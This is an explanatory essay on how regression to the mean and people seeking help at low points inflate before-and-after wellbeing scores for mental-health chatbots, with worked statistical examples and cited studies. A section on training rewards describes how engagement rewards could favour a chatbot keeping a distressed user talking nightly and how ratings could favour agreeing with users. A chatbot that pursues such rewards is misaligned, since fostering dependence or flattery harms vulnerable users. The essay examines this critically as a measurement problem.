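# Regression to the mean and crisis-timed help-seeking in mental-health chatbot outcome data

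## What a before-and-after wellbeing score contains

A mental-health chatbot is a program that holds supportive or therapeutic conversations with its users. Developers and researchers often judge these programs by before-and-after change, which is a person's later wellbeing or symptom score minus their score at the start. This measure is inexpensive and easy to understand, but it can include improvement that the chatbot did not cause. People often start or return to a source of support when they feel worse than usual (crisis-timed help-seeking), and many of them would feel better some weeks later anyway.

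On the day they install a chatbot, a person might score 16 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire on which higher scores are worse. Eight weeks later they score 10. The before-and-after change is −6, an improvement of six points. This means that the person now reports fewer or less frequent symptoms. The two scores alone cannot establish whether the chatbot contributed to the improvement.

### The questionnaires and how apps collect them

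The PHQ-9 has nine questions, one for each diagnostic criterion for depression. People rate how often over the last two weeks they have been bothered by problems such as poor sleep, tiredness, or "little interest or pleasure in doing things". Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients and set the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. A score of 10 is also the common cutoff for a probable case. Among 580 patients whom a mental-health professional interviewed separately, 88% of those with major depression scored 10 or more, and 88% of those without it scored less. The user in the example has therefore moved from the moderately severe band to the bottom of the moderate one. A one-step drop on six answers,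 from "more than half the days" to "several days", is enough to do that.

The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions, the same four answers and a total from 0 to 21. In *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder*, Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues (2006) also proposed a cutoff of 10, which correctly identified 89% of patients with the disorder and 82% of those without it. England's public talking-therapy services use a cutoff of 8, which in the 2006 data correctly identified 92% of patients with the disorder but only 76% of those without it.

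Scores on both questionnaires are fairly repeatable, but not perfectly so. When a professional asked patients the PHQ-9 questions by telephone within 48 hours of their clinic visit, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The group's average hardly changed (5.08 against 5.03). Individual scores rose and fell, but the changes nearly cancelled out in this group, which had not been selected for high scores.

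The edition of NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* that sets standards from April 2024 counts a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7 as reliable improvement, provided the other measure has not reliably worsened. Recovery requires both scores to end below their cutoffs. A person whose PHQ-9 score falls from 16 to 10 has improved reliably but not recovered, because 10 still counts as a case.

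*Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 1,122 patients in two depression trials to estimate how far a score must fall before a patient is as likely as not to report feeling better. The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7, but people who start with higher scores need a larger fall. A patient who starts at 16 needs a fall of 5 points for an even chance of reporting improvement, and 9 points for a three-in-four chance. The user in the example has therefore probably noticed a difference. The thresholds don't show what caused it, because the study pooled patients on an antidepressant, on placebo, in therapy and in usual care, assuming that a given fall in score feels much the same whatever its cause.

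Many apps replace the questionnaire with a single-item rating, one question that more people will answer on a phone. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. One item in the study reads "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole these days?" and is scored from 0 to 10. Others cover sleep (0 to 10), personal relationships (1 to 9) and the number of days the person left home in the past week. Higher scores on these items are better, the reverse of the PHQ-9.

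How an app collects its scores matters as much as how the questions are worded. Ash offers an optional questionnaire every two weeks and leaves each one open for seven days. The first appears at the end of the first session, so the "before" score may come after a conversation that has already lifted or lowered someone's mood. Change can be measured only for people who answer at least twice. NHS England warns that services with missing final scores can overestimate their effectiveness, because patients without one tend to have improved less. Its services give the questionnaires at every session, must obtain start and end scores for at least 95% of patients, and count anyone without a final score as not recovered. An app with optional surveys lacks these protections unless its developer adds them.

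### Two kinds of effect size

Researchers seldom report results in raw points, because studies use different scales. They divide the result by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average, and call this an effect size. The term refers to two different quantities. A within-group effect size is the average change in one group divided by a standard deviation. A between-group effect size is the difference in outcome between a treated group and a comparison group, divided by a standard deviation.

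Suppose a trial randomly assigns people to a chatbot or a waiting list. Both groups start with an average PHQ-9 score of 16, and the standard deviation is 5 throughout. After eight weeks, the chatbot group averages 10 and the waiting-list group averages 12. The within-group effect size is (16 − 10) ÷ 5 = 1.2 for the chatbot group and (16 − 12) ÷ 5 = 0.8 for the waiting-list group, which received nothing. The between-group effect size is (12 − 10) ÷ 5 = 0.4.

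Suppose the same company had instead run a single-group study, which measures users before and after but has no comparison group. It would have had only the 1.2 to report. A reader comparing that figure with a rival's 0.4 from a randomised trial would conclude that the first chatbot was three times as effective, when the two might be equally effective.

Gaps of this size occur in real data. The meta-analysis *Work-focused cognitive behavioural therapy for common mental disorders* found average effect sizes for psychiatric symptoms of 1.04 within groups and 0.28 between groups at the end of treatment. At follow-up, typically eight or nine months later, the effect sizes were 1.09 within groups and 0.11 between groups. Treated patients had kept their gains, but by then they were doing only slightly better than the comparison groups.

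The divisor is a further source of confusion. Some researchers divide by the spread of scores at the start or the end, others by the spread of people's changes. If scores are equally spread at both times and correlate at r, the two are related by

SD of changes = SD of scores × √(2(1 − r)).

If scores have a standard deviation of 5 and the correlation between before and after scores is 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the six-point improvement gives an effect size of 1.9. With a correlation of 0.2, the same improvement gives an effect size of 0.95. In *Standardized effect sizes are far from “Standardized”*, Harrer, Miguel and colleagues (2025) applied such variants to a database of depression trials and found that the average advantage of psychotherapy over control groups ranged from 0.65 to 1.24, depending on the method. A narrowly selected sample also makes the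 effect size larger for the same benefit, because its scores vary less and the benefit is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

### Where the six points can come from

Tong, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants*, separate at least five sources of change during treatment for depression. Applied to a chatbot, they give this sum:

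observed improvement = effect of the chatbot's content + attention and expectation + natural recovery + regression to the mean + outside events

The effect of content is what the chatbot's exercises, questions and advice achieve, such as teaching a user to interrupt worry at night. Attention and expectation cover the benefit of having something respond, of having taken a step, and of believing that help has begun. A program with quite different content might provide as much of this benefit. Natural recovery, or spontaneous remission, is recovery from an episode of illness without treatment. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people selected for an extreme score to score closer to their average when measured again. It requires only that scores fluctuate and that the first measurement falls on a bad day, so it can occur without any recovery. Outside events are whatever else happens during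 the eight weeks. The end of exams, a prescription from a doctor or a reconciliation can improve the score, and a bereavement can worsen it.

The two scores give the total change but not the size of its five components. A six-point improvement could include 3 points from content, 1 from attention and expectation, 1 from natural recovery, 1 from regression to the mean and 0 from outside events. It could equally include −1 from content, 1 from attention and expectation, 3 from natural recovery, 2 from regression to the mean and 1 from a new job. The chatbot's advice did harm in the second case, but the user's scores are 16 and 10 in both.

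Treating the parts as separate amounts is a simplification, because expectation and content can work together. For example, a person who expects an exercise to help may practise it more. The sum is still useful because studies can remove some of its parts. Tong and colleagues found that control groups in digital trials improved by about 0.36 standard deviations within eight weeks, and the content of the treatment under test cannot have caused any of that improvement.

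Measuring the chatbot's effect on a user would require knowing what would have happened to the same person without it, or with a different reply from it. If this user, who scored 10 after eight weeks, would have scored 12 without the chatbot, it lowered their score by two points. If they would have scored 10 anyway, it made no difference, and if 8, it held them back. No one can observe this for an individual, who either used the chatbot in those eight weeks or did not. A randomised trial estimates it for a group. Because chance alone decides who gets the chatbot, natural recovery, regression to the mean and outside events should on average be alike in both groups, so subtracting one group's result from the other's removes them.

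How much a comparison group removes from the measured effect depends on what that group receives. If it receives nothing, the difference between groups still includes the effects of the app's content, attention and expectation. If it receives a digital placebo, an app that resembles the tested one but has its active content removed, replaced or reduced, the comparison should also remove most of the effects of attention and expectation. Usual care may include real treatment. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* reports that, in the depression trials it analysed, usual-care groups improved by 0.64 standard deviations and waiting-list groups by 0.37. A between-group effect size is therefore hard to interpret unless the comparison group is stated.

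### Why a developer might train on wellbeing

Developers can use before-and-after scores to train a chatbot as well as to evaluate a finished one. They can do this through reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and feedback. The chatbot chooses its replies using a learned rule called the policy. Training adjusts the policy using a reward, a number that measures how well things went, so that replies with high rewards become more likely and replies with low rewards less so. *Optimizing Conversational Product Recommendation via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a sales assistant that talks with real or simulated users, receives a reward based on how the conversation turned out, and learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible over time. A sale can supply the reward for that assistant, but the developer of a support chatbot has to decide what to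 use instead.

Engagement is the obvious candidate, because every app already records it. According to *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025), most recommender systems of this type are rewarded for clicks, views or viewing time, which can favour provocative material at the expense of users' wellbeing. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a reward for Pinterest that adds up a user's actions over the rest of the session, weighted by type and with later ones counting for less, and subtracts for signs of a poor experience. In a support chatbot, an engagement reward would keep growing while a user lies awake and talks to it every night, and would stop growing once the user recovers and deletes the app.

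Ratings are the other common choice. Users press a thumbs-up, or people pick the better of two replies, and the developer trains on their choices. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for wellbeing, objects that such judgements cover a single session and so favour whatever feels supportive at that moment, often agreement with the user's own view. A reply that urges someone to make a difficult phone call may get a poor rating at the time but help them within days. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise argues that training should aim at long-term wellbeing instead of immediate satisfaction.

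Some developers of mental-health chatbots already describe their products in these terms. Van Swearingen and colleagues, two of whom work for the company behind Ash, define a purpose-built tool partly as one whose reinforcement learning rewards health improvement and clinical appropriateness, in addition to or instead of use and satisfaction. This is appealing because the reward would then measure what the product is meant to achieve.

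*Position* concedes that such outcomes are harder to train on than clicks because they arrive late and seldom. The median user in the Ash study sent 510 messages in four weeks, and the study compared just two questionnaires. The simplest training signal from such a pair is a change reward, equal to the user's later wellbeing minus their wellbeing at the start. On the PHQ-9, the subtraction is reversed because lower scores are better. The chatbot would receive a reward of +6 for the user who went from 16 to 10, even if all six points had come from natural recovery.

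## How regression to the mean produces improvement

If a study admits people because their PHQ-9 scores are high, regression to the mean can lower the group's average by two or three points even if nobody receives help. A researcher can calculate this fall in advance from the spread of scores in the population, the cutoff for admission and the correlation between people's first and second scores.

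### A stable level and a temporary part

In test theory, an observed score X is the sum of a stable level T and a temporary part E (X = T + E). T is what the person's average score would be over many occasions. E is whatever raised or lowered the score on this occasion, such as a bad night, an argument or a hastily read question. University of Colorado Boulder's *gain scores and regression fallacy* (2022) states, "We can't disentangle T and E for any individual." But a high score is more likely to have been raised by E than lowered by it.

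In a population that averages 8 on the PHQ-9, people who score 16 on a given day have different usual scores. Some usually score 16. Others usually score 11 but have had a bad fortnight, and a few usually score 21 but have had a good one. People who usually score 11 far outnumber those who usually score 21, because 11 is much closer to the population average, so the group's average usual score is below 16. When the same people answer again some weeks later, their new temporary circumstances are as likely to put them below their usual scores as above them, so the group's average moves towards its usual level.

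Let X₁ = T + E₁ be the first score and X₂ = T + E₂ the second, where T is the person's stable level and E₁ and E₂ are temporary ups and downs. The temporary parts average zero, have the same spread on both occasions, and are unrelated to each other and to T. Scores in the population have mean μ and standard deviation σ on both occasions. In this model, the correlation between the two scores, ρ, is also the share of the variance (the squared standard deviation) that comes from stable differences between people. If ρ is 0.6, stable differences account for 60% of the variance and temporary ups and downs for the other 40%.

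If both parts follow the bell-shaped normal curve, people who first score x can expect a later score of

μ + ρ(x − μ).

On average, people's later scores are a fraction ρ as far from the mean as their first scores, where ρ is the correlation between the two. With a mean of 8 and a correlation of 0.6, people who start at 16 would later score an average of 12.8. This 3.2-point fall is more than half of the six-point improvement in the earlier example of a user who went from 16 to 10.

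### The expected fall above a cutoff

Studies usually admit everyone above a cutoff c, so the next step is to average over all of them. The standardised cutoff, z = (c − μ)/σ, gives the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations. On a normal curve, people above the cutoff score on average σ·λ(z) above the population mean, where

λ(z) = φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z (its density), and 1 − Φ(z) is the area under the curve above z, which is the share of people who pass the cutoff. Since the group keeps only a fraction ρ of its distance from the mean, its average score should fall by

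(1 − ρ)·σ·λ(z).

The fall is larger when scores are less stable (lower ρ) or more widely spread (larger σ), and when the cutoff is more extreme (larger z). Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, likewise report that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only people chosen by their first score.

### A worked PHQ-9 example

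Suppose, for illustration, that PHQ-9 scores in some population have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 5.5, that a study admits people who score 10 or more, and that scores some weeks apart correlate at 0.6. The standardised cutoff is (10 − 8)/5.5 = 0.36. The standard normal density there is 0.373 and the area above it is 0.358, so their ratio, λ, is 1.04. The people admitted therefore average 5.5 × 1.04 = 5.7 points above the population mean, or about 13.7. At the second measurement they should average 8 + 0.6 × 5.7 = 11.4, a fall of 2.3 points with no treatment.

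Out of 1,000 people in this population, 358 meet the cutoff of 10. About 137 of them, or 38%, score below 10 the second time, and a study that followed only the 358 could report that 38% no longer met the threshold for probable depression. About a fifth of the 358 improve by 6 points or more, which England's talking-therapy services count as reliable improvement on the PHQ-9. Another 137 people move from below 10 to above it, and the population average stays at 8. The study doesn't measure these people because they did not qualify at the start.

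The same 2.3-point change can look modest or large as an effect size, depending on which standard deviation it is divided by. Dividing by 5, a typical standard deviation for a mixed sample, gives a within-group effect size of 0.46. The cutoff has removed everyone below 10, so the starting scores of the people admitted have a standard deviation of only about 3.0, and dividing by that gives 0.77. By the second measurement, the group's scores have spread out again to a standard deviation of about 4.7, and dividing by that gives 0.48.

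The correlation matters even more. The table keeps the same population and cutoff and changes only ρ.

| Correlation between the two scores (ρ) | Average at start | Expected average later | Fall in points | Effect size with SD 5 | Effect size with SD 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.16 |
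| 0.2 | 13.7 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 1.54 |

A stricter cutoff also makes the fall larger. If the study admits only people who score 15 or more, the group's average score starts at 17.6 and, with a correlation of 0.6, should fall by 3.8 points.

The realistic correlation depends on the time between measurements. PHQ-9 scores taken within 48 hours of each other correlated at 0.84 in the clinic patients described earlier, which would produce a fall of only 0.9 points here. Over eight weeks the correlation should be lower, because people's moods change. Some people recover from an episode of depression while others begin one, and in a stable population the two roughly balance. A group chosen for high scores contains many people who are due to recover and few who are about to fall ill. The formula therefore counts some natural recovery as regression to the mean when ρ comes from measurements weeks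 apart. Adding a separate estimate of natural recovery then risks counting the same points twice.

### Skewed and bounded scores

Real PHQ-9 scores do not follow a normal curve. They are whole numbers, and in most populations they bunch near the bottom with a long tail towards the top. The normal curve in the example would put about 7% of people below zero, the lowest possible score. Allowing for whole-number scores by placing the cutoff at 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10, only reduces the fall from 2.3 points to about 2.2.

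Skew can matter more. Suppose a population's scores follow an exponential distribution, with scores most common near zero and steadily rarer above it, and that the mean and standard deviation are both 5. People who score above 10 in this population average 15, which is 10 points above the mean. If they keep 60% of that distance when measured again, their average falls by 4 points. In a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, people above 10 would start at an average of 12.6 and fall by 3.1 points. The fall is larger in the skewed population because its long tail puts the selected group's average further above the mean.

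Temporary changes are also lopsided at the ends of the scale, because someone at 0 can't improve and someone at 27 can't get worse. People at the top, middle and bottom of the scale may therefore keep different fractions of their distance from the mean, in which case a single ρ doesn't describe everyone. The formula is best used as a rough estimate. A researcher with records of enough untreated people measured twice could instead look up how those who started above 10 scored later.

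### The effect also runs backwards in time

Regression to the mean got its name from *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (Galton, 1886), which compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their 205 pairs of parents. Galton multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's. On average, the children's heights were two-thirds as far from the population average as their parents' average height was. Galton thought this happened because children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose average height is ordinary, and this dilutes the parents' tallness.

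However, Galton also read the same table in the other direction, from children to parents, and found that the parents' average height deviated only one-third as much as the child's. Exceptionally tall people therefore tend to have parents who are closer to average height than they are. This follows from the imperfect correlation between parents' and children's heights, and inheritance can't explain it because parents don't inherit from their children. The fractions for the two directions differ because the average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height.

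Depression scores behave in the same way. In the example, people who score 10 or more at the second measurement average 13.7 then and 11.4 at the first, so the group seems to have got worse by 2.3 points. The population, questionnaire and dates are the same as before, and only the score used to select people has changed. For this reason, a company would see deterioration if it looked back at the first scores of its most distressed current users, just as it would see improvement if it followed its most distressed new users.

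Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, simulates two blood-pressure readings for each of 1,000 untreated people. The average is about 90 on both occasions, and the two readings correlate at just under 0.8. A doctor who remeasures only the 285 people whose first reading was above 95 finds that their average has dropped by more than 2 points. The formula gives a similar expected fall of 2.1, using a correlation of 0.79 and a standard deviation of about 8.2, implied by the spread of the readings. Remeasuring everyone would correct the impression of improvement, because it would include the people whose readings rose past 95.

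### Why change correlates with the starting score

Regression to the mean also affects scores in unselected groups. The average may not change, but high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise, so change correlates negatively with the starting score, whether higher scores mean better or worse health. On the PHQ-9, scores fall most for the people with the most symptoms, and on a wellbeing rating, where higher is better, scores rise most for the people with the lowest ratings. On both scales, the people who were worst off at the start seem to benefit most.

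The pattern can be strong even when the two measurements are unrelated, as with two rolls of a die. The roll after a six averages 3.5, a change of −2.5, and the roll after a one averages 3.5 too, a change of +2.5. Over many pairs of rolls, the first roll and the change correlate at −0.71. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, call the cause mathematical coupling, which arises when one variable is part of another. Change is the later score minus the starting score, so a chance event that raises the starting score by three points also lowers the change by three.

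If σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the first and second scores, the correlation between starting score and change is

(ρσ₂ − σ₁) ÷ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

When the two spreads are equal, this simplifies to −√((1 − ρ)/2). At a ρ of 0.6 it is −0.45, and it reaches zero only if the two scores are perfectly correlated. Researchers commonly test whether a correlation differs from zero, but Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022) point out in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* that this is the wrong comparison here, because we should expect a clearly negative value when treatment does nothing.

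Regression to the mean has misled medical researchers before. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs found that patients with the highest pressure at the start had the largest falls, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked best in those patients. According to Chiolero and colleagues, the relationship disappeared under apparently appropriate analysis. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) recounts that physiologists and psychologists had named the general pattern the "law of initial values".

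A negative correlation can still reflect a real effect. Goldsmith and colleagues defend a rule from stroke research that most patients regain about 70% of the movement they could regain. Critics had objected that mathematical coupling alone could produce such a result. Goldsmith and colleagues argue that if the worst-off patients truly gain more than the others, later scores vary less than the first ones, whereas regression to the mean alone leaves the spread of a whole population unchanged. A later variance clearly smaller than the starting variance is therefore evidence of more than regression, although a scale's upper limit can also squeeze scores together.

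This test is of little use in a chatbot study that admits only people above a cutoff. In the PHQ-9 example, the standard deviation of the selected group grows from 3.0 to 4.7 without treatment, because the cutoff made the starting spread artificially narrow. That growth could easily hide a real narrowing caused by the chatbot.

Another approach, Blomqvist's method, corrects the relationship between starting score and change using a separate estimate of measurement error. The corrected slope is (b + k)/(1 − k), where b is the observed slope of change on starting score and k is the share of variance due to measurement error. Chiolero and colleagues tested the method on simulated records of children's body mass index, in which heavier children truly gained more. The plain correlation between starting value and change was too low every time, while Blomqvist's method recovered the true value on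 average when the measurement error was known accurately.

In the PHQ-9 example, b is −0.4, so each extra point at the start goes with an extra 0.4 points of improvement. If measurement error made up 40% of the variance, the corrected slope would be zero. If it made up only 16%, as the 48-hour correlation of 0.84 suggests, the corrected slope would be about −0.29. This remaining slope would reflect real change in how people feel, but the correction cannot show that a treatment caused the change, because people who would have recovered anyway produce the same slope.

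### "The worst-off improved most"

In a group chosen for poor scores, people who start with worse scores can be expected to improve more on retesting. The textbook chapter *Limitations of the pre-post design* describes this pattern as the ordinary result of regression to the mean. Yet developers and researchers often present larger gains among the most distressed users as an encouraging sign that the product helps those who need it most.

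Furrow (2019), in *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing*, raised regression to the mean as an objection to a study of undergraduate laboratory courses, which had suggested that guided-inquiry teaching may help less-prepared students in particular. The researchers had sorted students into quarters by their first test score and compared the gains. If scores were normally distributed and the two tests had a correlation of 0.6, the bottom quarter would gain about half a standard deviation even if nobody had learned anything, and the top quarter would lose as much. Furrow recommends simulating or shuffling the data to find the pattern expected without any effect, then comparing the observed gains with it.

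*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) shows the same pattern. The study followed 125 adults who used a prototype from the company Spring Health for two weeks, with no comparison group. Depression scores on the PHQ-8 (the PHQ-9 without its question about self-harm) improved by 0.32 standard deviations overall, and the predicted improvement for people who started at 15 was 0.84. The paper treats these results as exploratory.

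The analysis included only people who scored 5 or more at the start. In the illustrative PHQ-9 population, with a correlation of 0.6, regression to the mean would lower the average score of such a group by 1.1 points and that of people who start at 15 by 2.8 points. The second drop is 2.6 times the first, the same as the ratio of 0.84 to 0.32. The match is partly luck, since the population mean of 8 is an assumption and the PHQ-8 is a slightly shorter scale, but a chatbot with no effect could produce a gradient of this shape.

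Graupensperger first screened people with two-question versions of the questionnaires, then gave them the full versions before they used the chatbot. Some unusually high scorers may therefore have already drifted back toward the mean by the official start, which would leave less regression in the measured improvement. But the analysis was restricted to people who scored at least 5 points at that start, so it selected on the starting score again.

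### The pattern in a large study of ChatGPT users

Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found the negative correlation in one of the largest experiments on chatbots and wellbeing, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The 981 people who completed the trial used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice versions, and to different kinds of conversation, and measured loneliness, socialisation with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

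People who socialised least at the start tended to socialise more later, while the most sociable tended to socialise less. This happened even though people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, and heavier use was associated with a decline in socialisation. Phang and colleagues name regression to the mean as a possible reason, and note that change correlated negatively with the starting value for all four outcomes.

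For socialisation that correlation was only −0.069. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the same trial, suggests stronger regression to the mean. In its models predicting final scores from initial ones, each extra point at the start went with an extra 0.88 points at the end for loneliness, 0.87 for socialisation, 0.76 for emotional dependence and 0.72 for problematic use. If 0.87 were also the correlation between initial and final socialisation scores, and their spread stayed the same, the formula would give a correlation between initial score and change of about −0.25. If the final scores were spread just a tenth more widely, that correlation would weaken to −0.08, so its size is a poor guide to how much regression has taken place.

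The coefficients imply that regression would bring people who began one standard deviation lonelier than average (0.77 points on a scale from 1 to 4) about 0.09 points closer to the average. The equivalent figure for emotional dependence is about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Fang and colleagues also mention the limits of the scales as a possible cause. These limits probably matter for dependence, because the average was 1.45 and most people could hardly score lower.

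The study did not select participants for being unusually lonely, so regression to the mean should have had little effect on the average change. It does affect claims about who benefited. Fang and colleagues found that people with high initial dependence ended with lower dependence if they had used the more expressive voice version than if they had used text. Regression alone should lower high scorers' dependence equally in randomly formed groups, so this difference is better evidence than a fall among high scorers as a whole. But the study first measured dependence after participants had used their assigned version for a week. By then the versions may have influenced who scored as highly dependent, which would mean the high scorers in the two groups were no longer comparable.

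## Why people arrive at a low point, and what follows

In a study with a cutoff, the researcher picks the date of the first measurement and keeps the people who score badly on that date. An app that accepts everyone can still collect most of its first scores on bad days, because people choose when to install a chatbot and a bad week is a common reason to do so. A user whose first score is ordinary for the population may still be having their worst fortnight of the year.

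### Mood around a personal level

Suppose a person rates their mood from 0 to 10, with higher scores better, and that it fluctuates around a usual level m. Each week a fraction a of any gap from that level carries over, and new events push the mood up or down:

mood next week = m + a × (mood this week − m) + new events.

If new events average zero, a person who opens the app at mood x can expect, k weeks later, a mood of

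m + aᵏ(x − m).

A person whose usual mood is 6 might open the app when their mood is 3. If 60% of the gap between their current and usual mood remains after each week, their expected mood without any help is 4.2 after one week, 4.9 after two and 5.6 after four. A four-week study would record an improvement of 2.6 points. If low moods lasted longer and 80% of the gap remained after each week, the improvement would be 1.8 points.

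Any one person's mood will fluctuate more than this. If it has a standard deviation of 1.5 around its usual level, there is about a 4% chance that it is still at 3 or below after four weeks, so nearly everyone who started this low would have a better score.

In this model, the temporary part of a score fades gradually, so the model also gives the correlation between two scores for any interval between them. If stable differences between people make up 60% of the variance, scores one week apart correlate at 0.84 and scores four weeks apart at 0.65.

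The formula also applies to the weeks before this person opened the app. If the timing depended only on their mood that day, their expected mood was 4.2 one week earlier and 5.6 four weeks earlier. The average mood of many such users would form a V, with its lowest point on the day of installation. An app that starts measuring on that day records only the rising half.

### Every return can start a new recovery

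A user who has recovered may stop using the app and come back during the next bad week. If they return at 3 and the developer starts a new before-and-after comparison, the expected improvement is again 2.6 points. Three episodes like this in a year would add up to 7.8 points of recorded improvement, although the person's usual mood is still 6. The falls between episodes don't appear in the data because they happen while the person isn't using the app.

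Return visits can also hide a recovery, because someone who opens the app only on bad days and answers the follow-up questionnaire inside it gives both the first and the follow-up score on a bad day. This should matter less for frequent users, such as those in the study of the chatbot Ash by Van Swearingen and colleagues, where the median participant was active on 19 of the first 28 days.

### Suicide attempts before and after treatment begins

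Health records can show what happens before people seek help. *Suicide Attempts Among Patients Starting Depression Treatment With Medications or Psychotherapy* (Simon and Savarino, 2007) used insurance claims from a health plan in Washington state and northern Idaho to identify 131,788 new episodes of depression treatment. It counted suicide attempts from 90 days before treatment began to 180 days after.

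The overall rate of suicide attempts was 301 per 100,000 among people who got an antidepressant from a primary-care doctor, 778 among those who began psychotherapy and 1,124 among those who got an antidepressant from a psychiatrist. But in all three groups, attempts were most frequent in the month before treatment, next most frequent in the month after it began, and declined after that. The pattern was the same among people under 25, and it remained after the researchers excluded everyone who had combined medication with therapy.

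One earlier study found that suicide attempts were most frequent in the first weeks on antidepressants, and some people took this as evidence that the drugs raised the risk. Simon's team then found that attempts were even more frequent before patients started the drugs, which others took as evidence that the drugs were protective. Since psychotherapy patients show the same rise and fall, Simon and Savarino attribute the pattern mainly to people entering treatment in a crisis and then improving, as depressed patients tend to do even when a treatment has no specific effect.

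The study had no untreated group, so it can't show how far attempts would have fallen without treatment. An attempt can also be the reason a person is sent for treatment, which would produce a peak in attempts just before treatment starts even if most other patients were not at a low point. The records contain only 715 attempts, so they describe the timing of crises in a small minority of patients.

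### The dip before job training

Economists have studied the same problem with earnings. People who enter job-training programmes have usually seen their earnings fall shortly beforehand, a pattern called Ashenfelter's dip after Orley Ashenfelter, who identified it in 1978. In *Using the Longitudinal Structure of Earnings to Estimate the Effect of Training*, Ashenfelter and Card (1984) examined men who entered a US federal programme in 1976. After adjusting for inflation, these men earned about $200 less in 1975 than in 1970, while a comparison group's earnings rose by about $1,700. The paper models earnings as a permanent level plus a temporary part that fades from year to year, the same structure as the mood model above.

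In a later experiment, some applicants to a successor programme were randomly assigned to a control group that got no training. Smith (1996), in *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, reports from work with James Heckman that after the dip, the controls' average earnings returned to their earlier level within six months. This happened among men and women, and among adults and young people. In every group except adult men, earnings then rose above that level. In a before-and-after comparison, this recovery would have looked like an effect of the training.

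The estimated effect therefore depends heavily on the choice of "before" date. In *The Early History of Program Evaluation and the Department of Labor*, Ashenfelter (2014) recalls that estimates differed greatly depending on which period was treated as pre-treatment, and concludes that random assignment was the only transparent and credible solution. Another solution, which Ashenfelter and Card credit to Heckman and Robb, is to choose "before" and "after" dates equally far from the moment of selection. In the mood example, the expected score is 5.6 both four weeks before installation and four weeks after, so comparing those dates removes the spurious improvement.

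But the method works only if the researcher knows when selection happened. For men who finished training in 1976, Ashenfelter and Card estimated gains of $9 and $439 a year if selection depended on 1976 earnings, but losses of $736 and $873 if it depended on 1975 earnings. Chatbot developers know to the minute when a user installed the app, but they rarely have any scores from before then.

*The Pre-Program Earnings Dip and the Determinants of Participation* (Heckman and Smith, 1999) reports that changes in people's job status drove entry into training more than their earnings did. People who had just lost a job were especially likely to apply. Matching trainees with non-trainees on earnings is therefore not enough to make the two groups comparable. The equivalent for chatbots would be to match a user who scores 3 after an argument last week with a non-user who has scored 3 for years. Only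 the user is likely to recover soon, even without the chatbot.

The way a survey asks about earnings can also hide the dip. Smith found a dip among adults eligible for training in a survey that recorded earnings month by month, but not in one that recorded little more than a typical wage for each job. When Smith averaged the monthly figures over each spell of employment, the dip disappeared from the first survey too. The PHQ-9, which asks about the last two weeks, should likewise understate a low mood that lasts only a few days. A rating of current mood would capture that low in full and would then show a larger recovery.

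### When people turn to chatbots

Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, asked 53 US adults to describe one occasion when they had turned to an AI chatbot in a mental-health crisis. For 40%, the trigger was a distressing event in a relationship, such as a bereavement, a partner's infidelity or a family fight. Another 28% described the worsening of an existing condition, and 25% described feeling generally overwhelmed. Four people were actively suicidal.

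Relationship triggers were sudden events, so many people who reported them probably arrived at or near the bottom of a dip. The other two common triggers had built up gradually. One person turned to a chatbot because their depression had worsened despite medication, and the mood model gives less reason to expect a quick recovery in a case like this. The survey can't show how common either pattern is among all users, because it recruited only people who had used AI in a crisis.

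Because chatbots are easy to access, people should tend to start using them close to their low point. About a third of the respondents said they had no professional or friend available at the time, including some who had a regular therapist. One respondent wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort". A patient who waits for therapy has time to recover before the first session. In the mood example, someone who decides to seek help at 3 and starts eight weeks later would already be back at about 5.9, so a before-and-after score would include almost none of the recovery. Someone who opens an app the same evening would start at 3, so any later recovery would count as improvement.

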